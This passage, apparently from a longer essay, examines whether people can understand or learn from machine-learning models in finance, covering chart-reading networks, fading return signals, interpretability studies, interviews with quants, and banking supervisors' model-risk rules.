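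The experiment closest to finance used real loans from the American platform Lending Club. Online workers decided whether to approve each loan after seeing its main facts and a computer-generated face. The face represented an algorithmic assistant, not the borrower, and its expression varied in several ways, such as how happy or trustworthy it looked. The network learned from the workers' decisions which expressions to show. The workers' accuracy was 57.5% without advice and 69% with the trained faces, while the machine alone reached 73%.

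The faces conveyed more than the predicted decision, since accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled them among loans for which ĥ predicted the same decision. But workers were almost equally accurate when shown the model's estimated probability instead. Of the workers who saw faces, 83% said they used the loan data at least as much as the advice, compared with 47% of those who saw the probability.

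The workers weren't experts, and the researchers recruited new ones for each round so that learning would not affect the results. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a representation made for them, which is different from acquiring a concept. A loan officer who relied on the faces might make better decisions for years and still be no better than before without the system.

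## Why market signals are harder to learn than chess concepts

The last two of the five premises behind learning from machine-only concepts are that the learner can check what she has understood and that it stays true while she learns it. Markets put both in doubt. An analyst who studies a return-prediction model can guess its forecast for a stock and check at once whether she has read the model correctly, but she can't look up whether the forecast was useful. A strong engine's evaluation of a chess move is usually sound, while a good model's forecast of tomorrow's return is only slightly better than a coin toss, and it takes many returns to show even that small advantage.

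### Twenty years of daily forecasts

A daily signal that correctly predicts whether the market will rise or fall 52% of the time is not unusually weak. The labelled news features in Chen and colleagues' backtest produced a Sharpe ratio of 5.22 from predictions that were right 51.45% of the time. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) notes that forecasts rarely explain more than 5% of the variation in returns. If forecasts and returns both follow bell curves, a forecast that explains 5% gets the direction right about 57% of the time, and one that is right 52% of the time explains only about 0.4%.

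A trader wants to tell this signal from a coin toss. By the usual standards, she accepts a 5% chance of mistaking a coin toss for a signal and wants an 80% chance of recognising a real one. The number of independent trials she needs is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48)) / (0.52 − 0.50)]² ≈ 4,900,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. With 252 trading days a year, that is more than 19 years of daily forecasts. The edge over a coin toss is squared in the denominator, so a signal that is right 51% of the time needs four times as long. One that is right 60% of the time needs about 200 trials, or less than ten months.

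Teaching experiments have the same problem. The four grandmasters solved 52 puzzles between them in each phase. To detect a rise from 50% to 52% in analysts' accuracy, a similar study would need about 9,800 forecasts before the lessons and as many after. Analysts could reach that number by practising on old charts whose outcomes are already known, but the charts would have to be independent of one another, and the lesson would have to hold for new ones.

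### Why more stocks help only up to a point

Most signals rank hundreds of stocks at once, which speeds things up. If 500 daily forecasts were independent, the trader would have her 4,900 trials in ten days. In practice, one interest-rate decision can make the forecasts for fifty banks right or wrong together. If the average correlation between the successes of any two forecasts is ρ, then N forecasts carry as much information as

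N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 500 stocks and a correlation of only 0.05, that is 500 / 25.95, or about 19, so the trader needs a year instead of ten days. Increasing the number of stocks to 5,000 barely helps, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. With a correlation of 0.2, 500 stocks are worth about five, and she needs nearly four years.

Funds reduce the correlation by buying the stocks a signal ranks highest and betting against the ones it ranks lowest, so that moves in the whole market largely cancel out. They can't remove it completely, because the stocks a signal ranks highest often have something in common. If a signal favours firms with little bank debt, for example, a fund that follows it is making much the same bet on hundreds of stocks.

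At the same standards, a trader needs about (2.8 / S)² years to distinguish a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of S from one that earns nothing above the risk-free rate, if yearly returns are independent. That is about 31 years for a ratio of 0.5 and two years for a ratio of 2. Some strategies therefore give quick feedback, but the feedback is on the whole portfolio. The portfolio can make money even if an analyst is wrong to believe that the model tracks bank debt.

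### Signals that fade

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff studied 97 published predictors of stock returns. For each predictor, they built a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and bet against the fifth with the worst. They then compared the portfolios' returns over three periods: the years the original study covered, the years between the end of its data and publication, and the years after publication.

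The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month in the original data. It earned 26% less than that between the end of the data and publication, and 58% less after publication. Statistical flukes could explain at most the 26% decline, because some of it may have come from traders who had read a draft. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictor from the publication and traded on it. Trading volume in the relevant stocks also rose after publication, as did bets against those the predictor ranked low.

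The decline also slows feedback. If a portfolio's volatility stays the same and its return above the risk-free rate falls by 58%, confirming that the signal still works takes nearly six times as long.

Predictors that use only prices and trading data faded more than others, which is a problem for anyone learning to read charts. Predictors kept more of their returns where the stocks were expensive or risky to trade. In *Anomalies across the globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2020) later examined 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Publication therefore seems to weaken a signal most where investors can put enough money into trading on it.

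Relationships can also change for reasons other than traders' actions, for example when a central bank changes how it sets interest rates. Statisticians call this *posterior drift*, meaning that the same inputs come to imply different outcomes. Chess has neither problem. A bishop on g5 has the same effect however many players learn about it, at least against an opponent who hasn't prepared a reply.

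### A network that reads price charts

In finance, the closest counterpart to how AlphaZero represents a chess position is how a neural network represents a price chart. In *(Re-)Imag(in)ing Price Trends*, Jiang, Kelly and Xiu (2021) trained such a network to predict returns from images of charts, without specifying which shapes to look for.

In *How does Convolutional Neural Network (CNN) predict stock returns?*, Dixon and Zeng (2024) rebuilt the network and described its inputs. Each trading day is three pixels wide. A pixel on the left marks the opening price, a vertical bar runs from the day's low to its high, and a pixel on the right marks the closing price. A line shows the moving average, and bars at the bottom show trading volume. A five-day chart is only 32 pixels high and 15 wide.

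The researchers scale prices to fit the frame, so a share that rose from $10 to $11 and one that rose from $10 to $20 can produce the same picture. The picture also omits the firm's name and industry, so the network can learn only from shape and volume. Small filters slide across the picture, and the last layer gives the probability that the return over the next 5, 20 or 60 days will be positive.

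Dixon and Zeng trained their copy on charts from 1993 to 2000 and tested it on 2001 to 2019, as the original researchers had. Each week they bought the tenth of stocks with the highest probabilities and bet against the lowest tenth. For comparison, they tested a simple reversal rule that buys the past week's losers and bets against its winners:

| Strategy | Yearly return, equal amounts in each firm | Sharpe ratio | Yearly return, amounts in proportion to firm size | Sharpe ratio |
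|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart network | 80% | 7.18 | 23% | 1.57 |
| Weekly reversal | 59% | 3.15 | 25% | 1.10 |

Most of the network's strong performance comes from small firms. When stocks were weighted by firm size, the network earned slightly less than the simple rule, though with less risk. *Technical Analysis on Steroids* (2026), by BSIC, a student investment club at Bocconi University, reports that the original network's Sharpe ratio fell to just above 1 among the 500 largest stocks. Weekly trading is also expensive. In *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?* (2026), a similar network's profits were still statistically significant when each trade cost 0.1%, but they shrank sharply as costs rose.

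Comparing the original network with a later rerun can't show how much the signal has faded since Jiang and colleagues posted their paper in January 2021. With 20-day charts, the original network had a Sharpe ratio of 6.8 for 2001 to 2019, while *When Price Charts Rhyme* reports 4.46 for a rerun that covers 2001 to 2025. If the strategy had earned nothing after 2019 and its volatility had stayed the same, the ratio for the full 25 years would still have been about 6.8 × 19 / 25 = 5.2, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in the sample or the training.

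### Restating what the network learned

Jiang and colleagues tried to explain the network's forecasts with quantities that investors already use. According to *When Price Charts Rhyme*, standard measures of price trends, risk and ease of trading together explained only about 10% of the variation in forecasts between stocks. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression, which gives each input one weight, to the price and volume data behind the pictures, and it explained less than half of the variation.

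One simple rule, which LeCompte describes in *Machine-assisted Stock Price Pattern Analysis*, captured some of the pattern by favouring stocks that close near the low of their recent range. If a share has traded between $20 and $25 and closes at $21, it is a fifth of the way up its range, and the rule would favour it over a share with the same range that closed at $24. The rule worked well, but the full network generally beat it. An analyst could learn this concept in a minute. It also partly explains why the scaling matters, since a chart that fills its frame shows where the close sits within the range.

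Dixon and Zeng learned more by averaging the charts in the network's top tenth, pixel by pixel, and those in its bottom tenth. The average chart in the top group shows falling prices and an extremely low close on the last day. From these images, they derived four simple measures, including the past return and the last day's closing price and volume relative to previous days. The last day's close alone explained 15% of the variation in the network's predictions. Together, the four measures explained 31% of the variation in weekly predictions and 24% in monthly ones.

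The four measures did better at explaining the network's returns. When Dixon and Zeng built a portfolio on each measure, the four portfolios explained 73% of the variation in the network portfolio's weekly returns. That figure measures how closely the network portfolio's returns move with those of the four portfolios, not how much of its profit they account for. The unexplained 27% could contain much of the average return or none of it. Dixon and Zeng also chose the measures after seeing the average charts, so a proper test would use charts from later years.

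Averaging can also hide patterns, because if some charts in the top group rise steadily and others fall suddenly, their average may look like neither. Dixon and Zeng therefore separated stocks that had risen from those that had fallen, and found that the network had learned at least two patterns. It favoured fallen stocks with a sharp drop at the end, which tended to reverse and recover, and risen stocks with a steady climb and a slight pause on the last day, which tended to keep rising. A portfolio that used only the reversals earned 105% a year before costs, compared with 80% for the original mixture. Reading the model therefore produced a better strategy than using its output directly, although small firms and weekly trading make the profit just as hard to collect.

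The model in *When Price Charts Rhyme* finds the 1,000 past charts most similar to the current one and averages the returns that followed them, instead of forecasting directly from the current chart. Using a representation trained to place charts with similar later returns close together, it achieved a Sharpe ratio of 6.37, compared with 4.46 for the rerun of the chart network. An analyst can look up the past charts by date, but she is unlikely to study all 1,000, and the model's representation still determines which charts count as similar.

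The researchers also tested whether that similarity depends on patterns chartists already know. They found a direction in the model for each of 11 familiar patterns, such as an upward breakout, and steered the model away from each. The Sharpe ratio fell to 4.72 on average. Steering equally far from patterns they had discovered in the model reduced it to 3.45. The model represents the familiar patterns but seems to depend more on the discovered ones. People can describe some of these too, with names such as "isolated upward spike", but nobody in the study tried to learn them and then recognise them in new charts.

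### Market regimes in a Mamba model

With enough features and market history, a researcher can find structure that the model never learned. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) reported this about their own work in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*.

Mamba is a type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running internal state. A *selective gate*, Δ, controls how much of the old state it keeps and how much of the new input it lets in:

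new state = exp(ΔA) × old state + ΔB × input.

A is negative, so a larger Δ makes the model forget faster and respond more to today's data. The gate would plausibly open in a crisis, when last month's prices are a poor guide.

The researchers trained a six-layer Mamba model to predict five-day returns from 60 days of data. They describe the sample as 50 large American firms, chosen using only information available at the time, although their list of limitations refers to all the firms in the S&P 500. They labelled each day as a bull, bear or sideways market, using a statistical model of market returns, volatility and interest rates. They then used sparse autoencoders to split the Mamba model's states into features.

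In the first version of the study, the features identified the three regimes perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. F1 combines the share of a regime's days that a classifier detects with the share of its detections that are correct. The researchers also reported that different layers specialised in crises, noise and trends. These findings had passed the usual checks, including tests with random labels and with data from later periods.

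But the labels came partly from the same data as the model's inputs, and the network had been trained, through an extra output, to identify the regime. Roy and colleagues therefore repeated the study with four controls. They removed three inputs that overlapped with the labels, switched off the extra output, tested the features on labels from separate data, and ran the analysis on a network with random weights. The table shows F1 scores under these controls.

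| What predicts the regime | Original labels | Labels from separate data |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the trained network | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| Features of an untrained network | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| Simple regression on the inputs | 0.435 | 0.341 |
| Random features | 0.077 | 0.315 |

The features did worse than a simple regression on the original labels and were close to chance on the separate labels. The perfect score had required both the overlapping inputs and the extra output, and with only one of them the score was about 0.40. The control was incomplete because the inputs still included S&P 500 volatility, one of the quantities the original labels were based on.

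The explanation of the gate also failed. In the first layer, Δ averaged 0.725 in bear markets and 0.718 in bull markets. With A set to −1 for illustration, the network would keep 48.4% of its old state in a bear market and 48.8% in a bull market. No layer specialised in crises, and no group of features was specific to bear markets. A detector meant to spot regime changes was right 2.2% of the time, compared with 2.1% for randomly shifted dates.

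A few features survived, including one that had a correlation of 0.79 with the St. Louis Fed's index of financial stress, which was not an input. Another had a correlation of 0.77 with that index and 0.72 with official recessions. The researchers suspect that these features simply track volatility, which was an input and rises in a crisis. They also picked the features out of several dozen, and the best of that many correlations between slow-moving series can be high by chance.

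The financial Mamba in this study had learned almost nothing useful. On the full data, its return forecasts were slightly worse than always predicting the average, so the study isn't evidence that researchers can't read such models. It does show how easily a person could have "learned" three market regimes from this one. The features had names and passed tests, and an analyst who memorised them would have had no quick way to find out they were wrong.

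### Trading a signal nobody can explain

Chance patterns are a serious problem when people search through many signals. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate signals are real. At the standards used above, 16 of the real ones pass the test, but so do 49 (5%) of the 980 worthless ones. About three-quarters of the signals that pass are therefore flukes. For this reason, some investors refuse to trade on a signal unless they can give an economic reason for it.

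If a reviewer can find a convincing reason for 80% of the real signals but only 20% of the flukes, she keeps about 13 real signals and 10 flukes. She loses three real signals, but more than half of those left are real. If she is imaginative enough to find a reason for 80% of the flukes too, she keeps 13 real signals and 39 flukes. She still loses three real signals, and only a quarter of those left are real, the same proportion as before her review.

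In finance, it is easy to invent an explanation for almost any pattern. If prices keep rising after good news, investors underreacted, and if they fall back, investors overreacted. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, tested whether theory helps. They searched 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns, without asking why. Afterwards, the ratios they found kept about half of their original returns, much the same as predictors from published research. Published predictors backed by a theory of risk did no better. The search wasn't completely blind, since accountants design their categories to be informative, but the result still counts against treating a good explanation as strong protection against flukes.

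An explanation for a signal is more useful when it predicts something besides returns. *When Price Charts Rhyme* suggests that its signal finds stocks that investors have temporarily pushed down by selling in a hurry. If so, the profit should be largest where other traders find it hard to step in, and prices should recover without falling back. Both predictions held. The yearly return rose from 14% among the stocks where stepping in was easiest to 119% where it was hardest. About 58% of the decline reversed, and the recovery lasted through the six months the researchers followed. These checks come from the same 25 years as the signal, but they could have failed, and none required waiting decades for new returns.

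An explanation of why a signal makes money also helps a trader decide when to stop using it. McLean and Pontiff explain that if the profit is a reward for taking a risk, it can persist after everyone knows about it, whereas a profit from other people's mistakes should shrink as they learn. Without an explanation, she can judge only by the returns. If a signal with a Sharpe ratio of 1 stops working altogether, she needs about eight years of returns to establish this by the same standards.

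On the other hand, requiring a reason for each pattern rules out the same machine-only concepts that people might want to learn. Another way to guard against chance is to test the patterns in other markets, which doesn't require a reason. Jiang and colleagues found that patterns learned from American stocks predicted returns equally well in other countries, which is hard to explain if they were flukes in American data. This test is not completely independent, because foreign markets move partly with the American one.

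The reason a signal should work matters more when there is too little data to test the signal well. If an unexplained signal is used to trade thousands of stocks a week and has a Sharpe ratio of 7, about two months of results could be enough to show that it works, provided it keeps that ratio in real trading. With a signal that predicts the whole market once a month, an investor might not have enough data to tell even after a full career.

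### Twelve months of data and hundreds of coefficients

Such cases are hard to settle, as a dispute about predicting the whole market shows. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that models with far more coefficients than observations can forecast returns better than simple ones. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), which follows their method, uses 12 monthly observations and 600 random features at a time.

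To make one feature, a computer multiplies economic series, such as interest rates and dividend yields, by random weights, adds the results, and passes the total through a wave function. It repeats this 600 times with new weights. Ridge regression then chooses the coefficients θ that minimise

Σ (return − forecast)² + λ Σ θ²,

where λ penalises large coefficients. Without the penalty, 600 coefficients could fit 12 returns perfectly in endless ways, and a statistics student would expect the resulting forecast to be useless. Yet, as Laguerre recounts, the average return of the market-timing strategy increased with the number of features. The features are random, so they have no meanings for anyone to learn, which makes this about as unexplained as a signal can be.

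Nagel (2025) offered an explanation in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*. With so many features, the forecast is effectively a weighted sum of the past 12 monthly returns, with more weight on months whose economic conditions resemble today's. Within a single year, these are usually the most recent months. The complex model therefore buys when the market has recently risen, an old strategy called momentum.

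Suppose the forecast uses three past months, whose similarities to today are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, starting with the most recent, and whose returns were 2%, 1% and −1%. With a heavy penalty, the forecast is roughly proportional to 0.9 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.1, so the strategy buys. If economic conditions have just changed abruptly, the similarities might be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which reduces the total to 0.7, and the strategy buys only a third as much. Nagel calls the result volatility-timed momentum and argues that it happened to work well in the historical data. The similarities depend only on the economic series, so the method would favour recent returns even in a market where they predicted the wrong direction.

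Kelly and Malamud replied in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity* (2025), where they defended the general claim. That claim rests on a mathematical argument as well as on the 12-month example. If the true relationship is more complicated than any model, a larger model with a suitable penalty can come closer to it. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues that a model's forecasts can understate how predictable returns are, and uses up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on that predictability. Nagel could be right about what the 12-month strategy did even if Kelly and his co-authors are right about complex models in general.

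Drift makes the general claim harder to apply. Laguerre compares random-feature models with a forecast of zero and finds that, when relationships change, the complex model needs a stronger signal to beat that forecast. If the signal weakens after training, extra features make the distortion worse. A large enough penalty can protect against this in most cases. Laguerre uses that result to build a profitable strategy, so he doesn't conclude that complex models are useless either.

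Nagel's account helps a trader understand the model much better. Although she can't learn 600 random features, she can learn the rule "buy after recent rises, and buy less when conditions are changing fast", and expect losses when the market suddenly turns. She could also run this rule alongside the complex model to see whether the model adds anything. But if the model's extra returns had a Sharpe ratio of 0.2, she would need about (2.8 / 0.2)² = 196 years of returns to detect them.

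## How much understanding firms and supervisors settle for

Finding out whether a model adds anything would take 196 years, so a fund has to decide now whether to trade on the model's forecasts and how well anyone needs to understand them first.

### Models that managers refused to trade on

*The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) is based on 182 interviews with people at hedge funds, trading firms, banks, exchanges and regulators. The fieldwork ran from late 2017 to late 2020, before today's language models, and 45 of the interviewees were applying machine learning to investment, trading or risk. Hansen and Borch argue that machine learning replaces a fund's uncertainty about prices with a forecast it can act on, but leaves the fund unsure about the model if nobody can explain how it reached the forecast. They call this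 second uncertainty *critical model uncertainty*.

The term covers doubt about how a model works and doubt about whether it will keep working. A manager can understand how a model works and still doubt that it will keep working. If Nagel is right about the 12-month forecasting model, we know how it works but not whether momentum will remain profitable.

A quant (a developer of mathematical trading models) at a large British hedge fund told the researchers about a model that had done well in ten years of backtests. "It was the best we had ever done," the quant said. Senior management refused to trade on it because the developers couldn't explain where the predictions came from. Such caution can be justified, because a fund usually finds its best model by trying many. If its developers test 100 worthless and unrelated strategies on the same ten years of data, the best of them will have a Sharpe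 ratio of about 0.8 by luck.

Another quant, at an American hedge fund, wanted to know how a model would behave under stress, having learned to worry about this when pricing complicated derivatives. This amounts to asking for counterfactual simulation. The quant thought linear regression would always be around because people find it intuitive, whereas nobody can keep track of a network with ten or more layers. The same quant said that many traders have degrees in mathematics or physics but forget the material after a few years without practice, so a model that is clear to its developers may still be opaque to the trader who risks money on it.

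Hansen (2020), in *The virtue of simplicity*, found that quants deal with this problem by keeping their models as simple as they can. They like to cite Ockham's razor, the principle that one shouldn't add anything unnecessary. When they say they have a "feel" for a model, they mean that they understand its basic logic and can interpret its output, even if they can't account for every detail. That is a reasonable standard, but an untested feel is weak evidence of understanding. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people were good at predicting the output of a simple, visible model but still missed its obvious mistakes.

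Firms also have a commercial reason not to simplify their models too much. A former portfolio manager told Hansen and Borch's team that a model should be transparent enough to show its basic logic, but complex enough that competitors can't easily copy it.

### A firm that tried to explain its network

Some firms trade on deep networks. *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability* (Borch and Min, 2022) studied one that was trying to explain the predictions its network traded on. Tung's *Comprehending machine learning explainability* describes it as a high-frequency trading firm, which buys and sells within very short periods.

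Borch and Min find two elements in how people at the firm went about this. The anthropomorphic element is treating the machine as human-like, and the technomorphic element is adapting human thinking to the machine. Suppose a network sells a share just after a large buy order appears. A trader who reasons that the network "suspects a bluff" has given it a human motive. One who instead looks at how the balance of buy and sell orders changed over the last second is trying to think in terms of the network's inputs.

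Either habit could help a trader anticipate the network. The first is riskier because it is easy to invent a motive for a trade after the fact, and bluffing could explain many trades. A trader could check her explanation by writing down what she expects the network to do before it acts. A high-frequency firm is a good place to try this because it may produce thousands of predictions in a day or two, while a monthly strategy would take centuries to produce as many.

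Borch and Min compare the relationship to companionship between species. A shepherd can learn what a dog will do without knowing how its brain works, so the comparison allows for useful understanding that falls short of explanation. But the shepherd has learned from situations that recur. *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading* (Borch, 2022) uses 213 interviews to compare systems that follow human-written rules with systems that generate their own. People lacked insight into how and why some of the systems that generate their own rules arrived at them, and Borch finds that the risks change particularly when markets change dramatically. Experience with the model is least useful at those times because conditions no longer resemble the ones people learned from.

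Borch extended this research in a 2026 book, *Trading Beyond Understanding*, which describes "trading automatons", semi-independent systems that are growing opaque even to their designers. The book is based on more than a decade of fieldwork, which the University of Copenhagen says included over 200 interviews.

### An alarm and a phone call

One opaque model in Hansen and Borch's study needed very little explanation. The clearing division of a large European bank settles its clients' derivatives trades and finances their positions, so it loses money if a client fails. Every day its risk team estimates the most that each client's portfolio could plausibly lose by the next day, and asks for collateral to match. The estimate assumes fairly normal markets and doesn't show whether a client's trading software has broken.

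The head of the team gave the example of a client that normally makes one trade a second, or one every fifteen minutes, and suddenly sends ten thousand transactions in a second. The bank hired a machine-learning specialist, who built a neural network to find such anomalies without anyone defining them in advance. When the network flags a client, the risk managers can phone to ask whether the client has changed its strategy or something has gone wrong.

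Nobody has to know why the network raised the alarm, because staff can call the client and ask what happened. This gives them the quick feedback that traders usually lack, and a false alarm only means an extra phone call. But false alarms have to be rare. The team head put worldwide volume at eight to ten million transactions a day, so if the network wrongly flagged one in 100,000, staff would have to make 80 to 100 extra calls a day.

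The team also can't learn from the phone calls what the network missed. They would have to plant artificial malfunctions in old data and count how many the network caught. At a conference Hansen attended in 2018, a data scientist from a Dutch clearing bank presented a similar detector. Someone asked why the presenter's team had run only a limited number of tests. The presenter replied, "Because it works," and added that there were also deadlines.

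Staff in these studies come closest to anticipating what a model will do when the model is simple. They mostly learned to restrict the anomaly detector to a job in which a person checks each alarm and the model can't trade.

### What happened at BlackRock

The best-known case of a firm rejecting an opaque model comes from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. *BlackRock shelves unexplainable AI liquidity models*, a 2018 article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that the firm decided not to deploy two models. One was to forecast market volume, and the other redemption risk, the danger that investors will withdraw more from a fund than it can easily pay out. The decision covered only those two models, though people cite it as a verdict on AI. Neural networks had beaten other models in tests, but Stefano Pasquali, BlackRock's head of liquidity research, told a conference that "the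 senior people want to see something they can understand".

The managers' caution is easier to understand because these models would have estimated risks, not picked investments. Suppose an older model estimates that investors might withdraw 7% of a $10 billion fund in a bad month, and a network estimates 4%. If the managers follow the network, they can hold $400 million in cash instead of $700 million and invest the rest. If the network's estimate is too low, they will find out during a panic, when they have to sell assets at poor prices. Good results in ordinary months are weak evidence of how accurate the network will be in a panic, so the managers would want to know what the lower estimate depends on.

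Networks also had an obvious appeal here. In *BlackRock to use machine learning to gauge liquidity risk*, the firm explained that liquidity depends on many factors whose effects don't simply add up. An additive model might therefore lose more accuracy here than in consumer credit. The firm didn't reject AI in general either. Another Risk.net article, *BlackRock, State Street, AB are making AI work in risk*, describes risk managers at several fund companies using AI for practical tasks, including checks on how easily bonds will trade.

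### Analysts alongside models

Combining a person's judgment with a model's does not require the person to understand the model. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained an "AI analyst" on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators. It predicted stock returns better than most human analysts did. The machine did better when information was public and plentiful, while people did better when institutional knowledge mattered, as with firms in financial distress or firms whose value lay in intangible assets such as patents.

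Forecasts that used both sources were better still and had far fewer extreme errors. But an algorithm combined the sources, by taking the analysts' forecasts as additional inputs. The analysts contributed knowledge that the machine lacked, and combining the two did not require anyone to understand how the other forecasts were made.

Results are less encouraging when a person sees the model's answer and then makes the decision. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Working together tended to improve results where people outperformed the AI and worsen them where the AI outperformed people. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Few of the participants resembled equity analysts, but the pattern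 fits the investment game in which players who saw attributions overruled good predictions.

### What supervisors ask for

Banking supervisors have traditionally dealt with models through *model risk management*, a set of expectations about how banks document, test and monitor them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Many of these never mention explainability but implicitly require it, because a validator can hardly judge whether a model is conceptually sound, or a board challenge its results, without understanding how it works. The guidelines also require more scrutiny of riskier models and treat complexity as a risk, so they call for the most explanation of complex models, which are the hardest to explain.

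Regulators disagree about how well a bank must understand a model it buys, whose inner workings the seller may keep secret. The Emirati central bank considers a purchased model unfit for purpose unless the buyer fully understands it. Taken literally, this rule would exclude every commercial language model, because even the developers don't fully understand them. Japan's regulator accepts that validators may have to work with the best information they can get.

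Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise in a non-binding paper that gives their own views. Supervisors could permit a model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explainability if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would test the model often, monitor its outputs, keep people in charge, and install *circuit breakers*, which stop the model automatically in extreme conditions. The bank would also have to be ready to operate without the model at short notice.

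Where a model helps determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest a stricter *output floor*. If the standard formula requires $100 million of capital and the bank's own model only $60 million, a floor of 72.5%, the level in the current Basel rules, means the bank must hold at least $72.5 million. A floor of 85% for opaque models would raise this to $85 million. (The real floor applies to the bank's total risk-weighted assets, but the principle is the same.) A stricter floor limits the damage from undetected errors in the model, but it also removes much of the incentive to build a better one.

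American supervisors have moved towards asking banks for less. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced model risk guidance that dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as adapting to each bank's risks and size, and says it should matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for not complying. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, supervisors can still criticise a bank when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of law.

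The agencies left out generative AI and agentic AI, which carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision, saying that both are new and changing fast. The guidance therefore covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a language model that reads company filings and writes a verdict. It is less clear whether the guidance applies when a bank feeds a language model's internal numbers into an ordinary statistical model, as Chen and colleagues did with news. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a vendor's commentary, quotes a footnote that leaves the controls for excluded tools to each bank's own governance. The agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including the two kinds they left out.

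The OCC also withdrew its 2021 handbook on model risk. The handbook defined explainability by whether a bank's own staff reasonably understand how an AI system decides. This is one of the more useful definitions of the term, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited it. The handbook also called for banks to determine whether a model was explainable enough for its use.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets requirements for the people who oversee AI systems as well as for the models. It treats systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Trading models and corporate lending fall outside this category. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. These requirements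 were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reported that the EU had postponed its high-risk requirements, with a new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring.

The Act comes closer than the American guidance to requiring the abilities that would show someone can read a model. A bank could take it seriously by testing its overseers, for instance on whether they can pick out which applications the model will get wrong, or it could just send them on a course and file the certificates.

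### A person in the loop

Firms usually meet a duty of oversight by having a person approve the model's decisions, an arrangement known as a *human in the loop*. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, think it is more important that someone remains accountable overall.

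Simple arithmetic supports their doubts. Suppose a model decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 20 of these mistakes but also overrules 5% of the 950 correct decisions, or about 48. Wrong decisions rise from 50 to 78. She improves the result only if she overrules fewer than 20 of the correct decisions, or about 2%, and for that she has to know when the model is likely to fail.

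Speed is another difficulty. The clearing bank's clients have machines that send a few hundred orders a second, too many for anyone to approve individually. The bank's risk managers get involved after the alarm goes off.

Accountability doesn't require anyone to read the model, but it gives people a reason to insist on being able to. The managers at the British hedge fund and at BlackRock weren't approving individual forecasts, but they would have had to answer for the losses, so they asked for an explanation and rejected the models when they didn't get one. A manager accountable only for missed returns might have accepted them.

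### What firms say they understand

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of British financial firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% reported a complete one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues round the 46% to half and link it to the use of models from outside suppliers. The 34% deserves at least as much suspicion, because firms rated their own understanding and the questionnaire did not test it. When Baer and colleagues asked people whether they understood a simulated AI, their answers were only weakly related to how well they could predict it.

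In a newer survey of what bankers would accept, the research business FT Longitude questioned 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, sponsored it. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 63% would consider less transparent AI if it performed better. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, words the same result more strongly, as a willingness to use a black-box model. Executives who would consider such a model might still not use it, and their answer depends on the better performance being real, which is usually hard to establish.

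The bankers' answers are only weak evidence of a change from the refusals that Hansen and Borch heard about, because the bankers were answering a hypothetical question, while the fund managers were making decisions about a particular model.

The survey's other results matter more, because a bank that gives up on understanding a model needs other ways to control it. Only 19% of the executives said their bank monitors its models for drift in real time, and 42% said it has no "kill switch" for a model that crosses preset limits. At least 5% of the executives must belong both to this 42% and to the group that would accept an opaque model. EconoTimes also reports that on average 20% of a bank's models run outside its formal governance. The sponsors have an interest in such findings because they can sell the remedy. It would help if a supervisor funded a survey that asked the same questions.

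Ten per cent of the executives said AI already makes credit or risk decisions on its own at scale in their banks, and 76% expect this within five years.

### Testing and limits in place of understanding

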